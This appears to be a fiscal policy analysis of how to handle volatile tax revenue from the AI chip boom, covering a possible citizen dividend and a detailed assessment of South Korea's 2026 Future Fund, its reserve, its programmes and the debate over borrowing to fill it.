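Sweden has cut pensions by a rule like this. Its main public pension rises with average earnings, but if the system's debts exceed its assets, an automatic brake slows the increase or turns it into a cut. The brake and weak earnings together reduced the pension by 3 per cent in 2010, 4.3 per cent in 2011 and 2.7 per cent in 2014. A separate guaranteed pension for people with low incomes follows prices, so the brake doesn't affect it. Pensioners complained, but there was no serious unrest. The political parties softened the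 rule in 2009, just before its first use, by averaging the value of the reserve funds over three years, and also cut pensioners' taxes. Sweden's experience supports the design, though the cuts were small and Swedes trust their government more than most people do.

The floor has to rise with prices. Without indexing, it would lose a quarter of its value in ten years at 3 per cent inflation, without anyone voting to cut it. Iran's fixed payment lost its value in this way. The dividend needs no index, because it is a share of a fund. It should be the same for everyone and count as taxable income. High earners would then pay part of it back, and the state wouldn't have to decide who is poor. Iran's officials tried to do that using 15 million household forms and failed.

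The government could also copy Iran's frozen accounts and show every household its share of the dividend fund. That share would be about 11,900 at the start of year 5, and the state would pay out a fifth of it over the year. Households could see that the money the government saved in the boom was still there. But a visible balance also tempts people to demand all of it. In Chile, congress let workers withdraw about $50 billion from their private pension accounts over three rounds in 2020 and 2021.

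### Will people come to count on the dividend?

The main objection to this design is that people will soon stop treating the dividend as a bonus. A household that has received 180 a month for five years will have taken on rent or a car loan that relies on the money, whatever the law calls it. Adekaiyaoja and colleagues found that ordinary Nigerians had come to see cheap fuel as their rightful share of the country's oil wealth, although no government had promised that it would be permanent. Alaska's dividend has always varied, but a governor's political career still ended soon after he halved it.

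The objection is right that people will count on the money, so the design has to work even when they do. It does this partly by limiting how fast the payments fall. If AI revenue stopped completely after year 8, the dividend would hardly change in year 9 and would then fall by a fifth each year. The household's total would go from 886 to about 883 in year 9, 846 in year 10 and 817 in year 11. The cuts would hurt, but people would have time to move house or find more work. The limit protects poor families only if the floor alone keeps them out of poverty. Alaska had no such floor, so its cut pushed people below the poverty line.

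Paying the dividend once a year could also make cuts easier to accept. Alaska pays its dividend each autumn, and when the payment fell by 60 per cent in 2023, there were no riots. People would be less likely to mistake an AI dividend for wages if it came as a single yearly payment, separate from their monthly benefits. Very poor families might prefer smaller monthly payments, but they would also be the quickest to rely on them for rent.

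Politicians are a harder problem than households, because at every election some party will offer to guarantee the dividend, much as Mongolia's parties outbid each other on handouts. Parliament could require any law that raises the floor to name the broad tax that pays for the increase. A later parliament could drop that requirement, but it would have to do it openly.

The dividend could also grow too large to be a supplement. If AI revenue rose to 100 billion a year and stayed there, the formula would eventually pay 1,000 a month on top of a floor of 700, and advance notice would not be enough to prepare people for losing that much. The state could cap the dividend at a third of the floor, about 230 a month, and put the excess into a savings fund. At a 3 per cent return, each 100 billion saved would permanently raise the floor by 30 a month.

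## Testing the method on South Korea's Future Fund

South Korea's tax revenue fell sharply when the chip market slumped in 2023. The AI boom has since brought in far more tax revenue than the government planned to spend, and in December 2026 parliament approved a fund to save part of it. The steps described so far can therefore be tested on both a slump and a boom.

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. These firms make enormous profits when chips are scarce but can be losing money a year later, because a chip factory costs almost as much to run half empty as full.

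### The slump of 2023

The government collected 395.9 trillion won in national taxes in 2022 and 344.1 trillion in 2023, a fall of 13 per cent. It had budgeted for 400.5 trillion in 2023, so it ended that year 56.4 trillion short. In 2024 it fell short again, by 30.8 trillion.

Corporation tax accounted for about 23 trillion won of the fall in tax revenue in 2023. Capital gains tax fell by roughly another 15 trillion because of a weak property market, which had nothing to do with chips. Much of the effect of the chip makers' losses on tax revenue came a year later. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and Samsung owed no corporation tax for that year, for the first time in about half a century. Corporation tax therefore fell again in 2024, from about 80 trillion to 63 trillion, although chip sales were already recovering.

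The government decided not to borrow more to fill the gap. By law it had to pass on 19.24 per cent of domestic taxes (national taxes other than customs duties and a few earmarked ones) to local governments and 20.79 per cent to education offices, which run the schools. About two fifths of any shortfall in these taxes therefore came out of their grants automatically. In 2023 they received 18.6 trillion won less than the budget had promised, and many drew on their own reserves. The finance ministry also planned to take about 20 trillion won from a fund for defending the currency. The next year it took money from the state housing fund, among others, and planned to withhold another 6.5 trillion won of grants.

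The government also cut the 2024 research budget by about 15 per cent, and laboratories lost grants partway through their projects. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government defended the cut as a way to reduce waste, so the tax shortfall may not have been the only reason for it. It restored most of the money a year later.

### What the boom brings in

In 2025 SK hynix made an operating profit of 47.2 trillion won, and Samsung, which also sells phones and televisions, made 43.6 trillion. If the state had taxed all of this profit at that year's top rate of 24 per cent, it would have collected about 22 trillion. The firms actually owe less, because they get tax credits for new factories and earn some of their profit through foreign subsidiaries.

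Counting only corporation tax would have missed most of the early gain. National tax revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was 41.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier, but corporation tax contributed only 4.4 trillion of that, according to *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* (이, 2026, in Korean). The rest came from income tax on bonuses and property sales, VAT, and taxes on share trading. Not all of this revenue depends on chips, but a chip slump would probably reduce bonuses and share trading well before it reduced corporation tax.

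Large firms then paid tax on their first-half profits in August and September. By late September the government expected to collect 465.4 trillion won in tax for the whole year, about a quarter more than in 2025. The original 2026 budget had assumed about 390 trillion. For 2027 the government expected some 200 trillion more than that, according to 이 (2026) in *최소 160조원대 ‘거대’ 미래대응기금 신설… “재정 저수지로 활용할 것”*. That would bring the 2027 total to roughly 590 trillion.

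The budget ministry counts 158.5 trillion won of that as above the long-run trend. If all of it came from corporation tax at the top rate of 25 per cent, companies would have to earn 634 trillion won of extra profit, seven times what Samsung and SK hynix made in 2025. Taxes on bonuses and share trading will supply part of it, so the profits don't have to be quite that large. But the 2027 budget clearly assumes a far bigger boom than the firms had reported by the end of 2025.

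The idea of a "citizen dividend", paid to residents out of the windfall, surfaced in May 2026. If the state shared all 158.5 trillion won among its 52 million people, each would get about 3 million won, or $2,300. The National Assembly Budget Office expects above-trend revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. On that forecast, the dividend would fall to zero within two years of the first payment.

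The government chose a fund instead. On 2 December the Assembly passed a budget of 825 trillion won ($621 billion) for 2027, after the two main parties struck a last-minute deal (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026). Spending will rise by 13.3 per cent.

### How the Future Fund fills and empties

The fund's benchmark is the average yearly growth of tax revenue over the past ten years (Jun 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). When the government expects revenue above the benchmark, the excess goes into the fund. If revenue later falls below the benchmark, the government may move money from the fund back into the general budget.

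The ministry calls the money above the trend "windfall revenue". It uses "excess revenue" for tax that comes in above the official forecast for the year, and some of that also goes into the fund, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

The rule can be roughly reconstructed by extending the average growth in national tax revenue from 2016 to 2025, which was 6 per cent a year. At that rate, revenue would rise from 373.9 trillion won in 2025 to 420 trillion in 2027. The expected 590 trillion is 170 trillion higher, which is close to the ministry's figure of 158.5 trillion and the Assembly Budget Office's 167.8 trillion.

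But if the ministry moves the ten-year window forward each year, the boom will raise the benchmark. Once the window covers 2018 to 2027, the average will rise from 6 per cent to 9, because it will include growth of about 24 per cent in 2026 and 27 per cent in 2027. On a trend level of 430 trillion, three extra points would let the general budget spend about 13 trillion more in the first year, and the gap would widen every year after that. When the boom ends, the state will have raised its ordinary spending to match a trend that the boom created. Fixing the growth rate for several years, or letting an independent panel set it as Chile does for copper, would limit this.

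The reform also changes who loses money in a slump. Education offices will receive grants tied to economic growth and the number of school-age children instead of a fixed share of tax, and the total cannot fall from one year to the next. Schools would avoid a repeat of 2023, but the central government would have to cover the shortfall. Local governments still receive 19.24 per cent of tax revenue, now calculated after the deposit into the fund, so they miss most of the extra revenue from the boom but still lose money when revenue falls below the trend.

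The government proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won in September, and the Assembly approved a larger one.

| Trillion won | Proposed in September | Passed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| Reserve | 104.4 | 129.2 |
| Less borrowing and other uses | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| Total | 162.3 | 201.5 |

The extra 39.2 trillion is excess revenue from 2026, when domestic taxes came in 56.2 trillion above forecast (임, 2026, *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*). Of that 56.2 trillion, 10.8 trillion goes to local governments, 5 trillion goes to reducing new borrowing, and nearly all the rest goes into the fund.

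The last line of the split is the least clear. It includes the original 12.5 trillion to reduce borrowing and probably the 4.1 trillion of spending that the Assembly added to the budget. Press accounts don't itemise the remaining 17 trillion or so. Part of it may be the 5 trillion of support for the housing fund and the 6.9 trillion for programmes that the Assembly moved elsewhere, both of which 임 mentions.

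### What the programmes are

The 39 trillion for 2027 goes to four accounts: 13.7 trillion for new industries, 9.8 trillion for the regions, 9.0 trillion for education and talent, and 6.4 trillion for young people. The government describes all of it as investment in the future.

The Assembly's own staff found that more than half of the programme money in the September plan was for existing programmes. Reviewers for its finance committee sorted 129 spending programmes and found that the government had simply moved 53 of them from other budgets. *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제* (여, 2026) reports that these 53 cost 18.2 trillion won, or 40.1 per cent of the programme money. Another 17.2 per cent went to programmes that the government had moved and reorganised. Only 42.7 per cent, or about 19 trillion won, was for new ones. The account for new industries included 350 billion won for electricity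 discounts, part of which the state power company had been paying for.

A programme moved into the fund depends on revenue above the trend, which the Assembly Budget Office expects to end within two years. Before the move, a slump in chip profits was only one of many things that could reduce its funding. The move also frees 18.2 trillion won in the ordinary budget, and if the government spends that on something else, it can't easily move the old programmes back when the fund runs low.

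Many of the programmes are also hard to stop. *Future fund's misuse* (2026), a hostile editorial in The Korea Herald, reports that the Assembly Budget Office found nearly half of the proposed 45.4 trillion would go to recurring schemes such as child allowances, a basic income for farming and fishing communities and a savings account for young people. *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다…회계연도 예외 더 길게* (이, 2026) reports that the budget ministry, when asked what new and expanded programmes would cost in later years, said it could not yet make a reasonable forecast.

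The Assembly corrected part of this by moving 11 programmes, including the child allowance and the grants for births and marriages, from the fund to the general budget. A child allowance belongs there because families will need it whether or not AI firms are buying memory chips. But the Assembly didn't raise a tax to pay for it. It also added recurring spending, such as childcare fees for children under three, and covered the overall increase of 4.1 trillion from the fund's reserve.

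### Would the reserve last?

A reserve of 129.2 trillion won would have more than covered the shortfalls of the last slump, which came to 87.2 trillion won over 2023 and 2024. The government could have paid every local grant in full without drawing on the currency fund.

The next slump would start from a much higher peak. If revenue fell by 13 per cent from its 2027 level, the same percentage fall as in 2023, the state would lose about 77 trillion won in a year. This would barely affect the general budget, which relies only on revenue up to the trend. Revenue would still be 513 trillion won, about 60 trillion above the trend, even after the trend had grown by 5 per cent. That surplus would pay for the fund's programmes and leave some money to save. On this test, the fund works much better than the arrangements of 2023.

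The harder test is a return to the trend. Revenue would fall by about 27 per cent, twice as much as in 2023, and the Assembly Budget Office expects roughly this by 2029. Revenue could also drop below the trend. The table, in trillions of won, covers that case. It is based on the assumptions that revenue falls short of a trend level of 430 trillion by the same percentages as it fell short of the budget in 2023 and 2024, and that the programmes still cost 39 trillion a year.

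| After 2027 | Yearly demand on the reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue falls 13 per cent | None | Deposits continue |
| Revenue returns to trend | 39 | Lasts 3.3 years |
| Revenue falls below trend, as it fell short of budget in 2023 and 2024 | 100, then 75 | Runs out in the second year |
| The same, after the reserve loses 35 per cent on its investments | 100, then 75 | Runs out in the first year |

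The reserve in the September plan would have paid for its programmes for 2.3 years. The figure rises to 3.3 years partly because of the 2026 tax receipts and partly because of moving programmes elsewhere, which doesn't make them cheaper. If the 4.1 trillion of added spending continues and the fund keeps paying for it, the figure is 3.0 years.

In the third case the state would be about 46 trillion short in the second year, even if it had spent nothing from the reserve before the slump. It could pass part of the shortfall on to local governments through their 19.24 per cent share, as it did in 2023. It could also stop some of the programmes, but by then recipients of the rural basic income would have had several years to get used to it.

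The government can phase out the programmes gradually if it starts early. Suppose revenue returns to trend in 2029. If the government cuts spending on the programmes by 5.5 trillion won every year from then on, it spends 33.5 trillion in 2029 and almost nothing in 2035, and the reserve covers the whole cost. If it first waits two years to see whether chip profits recover, it spends 78 trillion in that time, and the rest of the reserve pays for only about two years of shrinking programmes. The Assembly Budget Office's forecast may be wrong, since it depends on guesses about chip prices two years ahead. But parliament had this official warning when it voted, and the budget contains no plan for 2029.

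### Borrowing 100 trillion to save 100 trillion

The government will keep borrowing while it fills the fund. Under the September plan, public debt would have risen by 106 trillion won in 2027, and the general budget would have borrowed 100.1 trillion while the fund put 104.4 trillion aside. On 26 November, 52 academics, including present and former heads of economics and public finance associations, published a statement opposing this approach. Kim Woo-cheol, president of the Korean Association of Public Finance, said it amounted to borrowing 100 trillion to build a 100-trillion reservoir. The academics want the state to save only out of a surplus, and only after weighing saving against repaying debt.

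The government paid an average of 4.07 per cent interest on the bonds it sold in October and gave 3.85 per cent as an example of what the fund might earn. On 104.4 trillion won, the difference would cost about 230 billion won a year.

Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's adviser on public finance, replied the same day that the 104 trillion was a financial asset and would not disappear. He asked whether it was sound economics to count debts but not assets. He argued that saving part of a good year's tax revenue for a crisis is as responsible as borrowing less.

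The interest cost is the weaker of the academics' two arguments. It is less than 5,000 won ($4) a year for each resident. By the earlier comparison of a reserve's yearly loss with the higher cost of borrowing in a slump, holding the money pays off if a crisis comes within about 23 years and raises the rate on a ten-year loan by half a percentage point. The interest cost would be larger if the government kept the reserve in the safest short-term bonds, as it should with money it may need at short notice. If those bonds earned 3 per cent, the final reserve of 129.2 trillion won would cost about 1.4 trillion won a year.

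A higher return would mean more risk. 박 (2026), in *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*, reports that Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, called the plan borrowing to invest in shares. South Korean shares would be an especially bad choice, because Samsung and SK hynix dominate the local market and their share prices would fall in the same slump the state was saving for.

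The academics have a stronger case when they question how much the state is really saving. *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설* (김, 2026) puts the planned 2027 deficit at 0.1 per cent of national output, excluding the surpluses of the pension and other social insurance funds. That is well below the 3.9 per cent planned for 2026, but it means the state roughly breaks even in the country's best year ever for tax revenue. Without the revenue above the trend, the same spending would produce a deficit of about 5 per cent. The fund's balance of 129 trillion won makes the state look richer than it is, since public debt will rise by about 100 trillion won in the same year.

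Ryu is right that borrowing and saving the same sum leaves the state no poorer, apart from the interest, but only as long as nobody spends the reserve. Spending a reserve is easier than borrowing again after paying down debt, because voters and lenders can see the government selling new bonds. But a government short of cash can also draw on a reserve at once, whereas in 2023 it withheld grants rather than borrow. If South Korea's politicians would do the same next time, a reserve protects local services better than lower debt does.

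The Assembly cut new borrowing by another 5 trillion won and allowed the government to repay bonds out of the reserve. After these changes, debt in 2027 should be 1,509.5 trillion won, or 48.0 per cent of output instead of 48.3. Kim Woo-cheol objected that a state that borrows to fill a fund and then repays debt from it is paying off debt with borrowed money. The option to repay does little harm, but selling fewer bonds would have been simpler.

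Two institutions took positions between the sides. The IMF welcomed the fund as a buffer against falling tax revenue but warned that paying for permanent or fixed spending with volatile income is risky. Kim Hak-soo of the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, wrote that the government should show that a separate fund does more good than repaying debt or borrowing less. He also wants the government to estimate how much cash it needs and what holding that cash costs, and to set clear rules in law for deposits, investment and withdrawals.

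### Who can spend the reserve

The government wanted to change the fund's main spending items by up to 30 per cent without asking parliament. *“미래대응기금 세수 변동성 취약… 국회 재정통제성도 약화 가능성”* (권, 2026) reports that reviewers for the finance committee had warned that the fund's revenue was unstable, that the government had wide discretion and that parliament had weak control. The final deal lowered the limit to 20 per cent, the usual ceiling for government funds of this kind. Applied to all 39 trillion won of programmes, that still lets ministers move up to 7.8 trillion won in a year. The limit doesn't apply when the government uses leftover money to repay bonds, which is reasonable because repaying debt wins ministers few votes.

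Ministries had met little resistance when they asked for money from the fund. The September plan listed 131 spending programmes for the fund, and the government put 125 of them (95 per cent) into the budget as requested or with more money. The government says it abolished some 2,100 other programmes in the same budget.

Parliament's conduct also gives some reason for doubt. It passed the budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) reports complaints from Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party. He said that the committee had in effect stopped examining the fund's bill, that a smaller group with no written record had settled the disputed programmes, and that the leaders of the two big parties had finished the deal in private. The deal tightened parliament's control, but it also took 4.1 trillion won out of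 the planned reserve a month before the fund was due to open.
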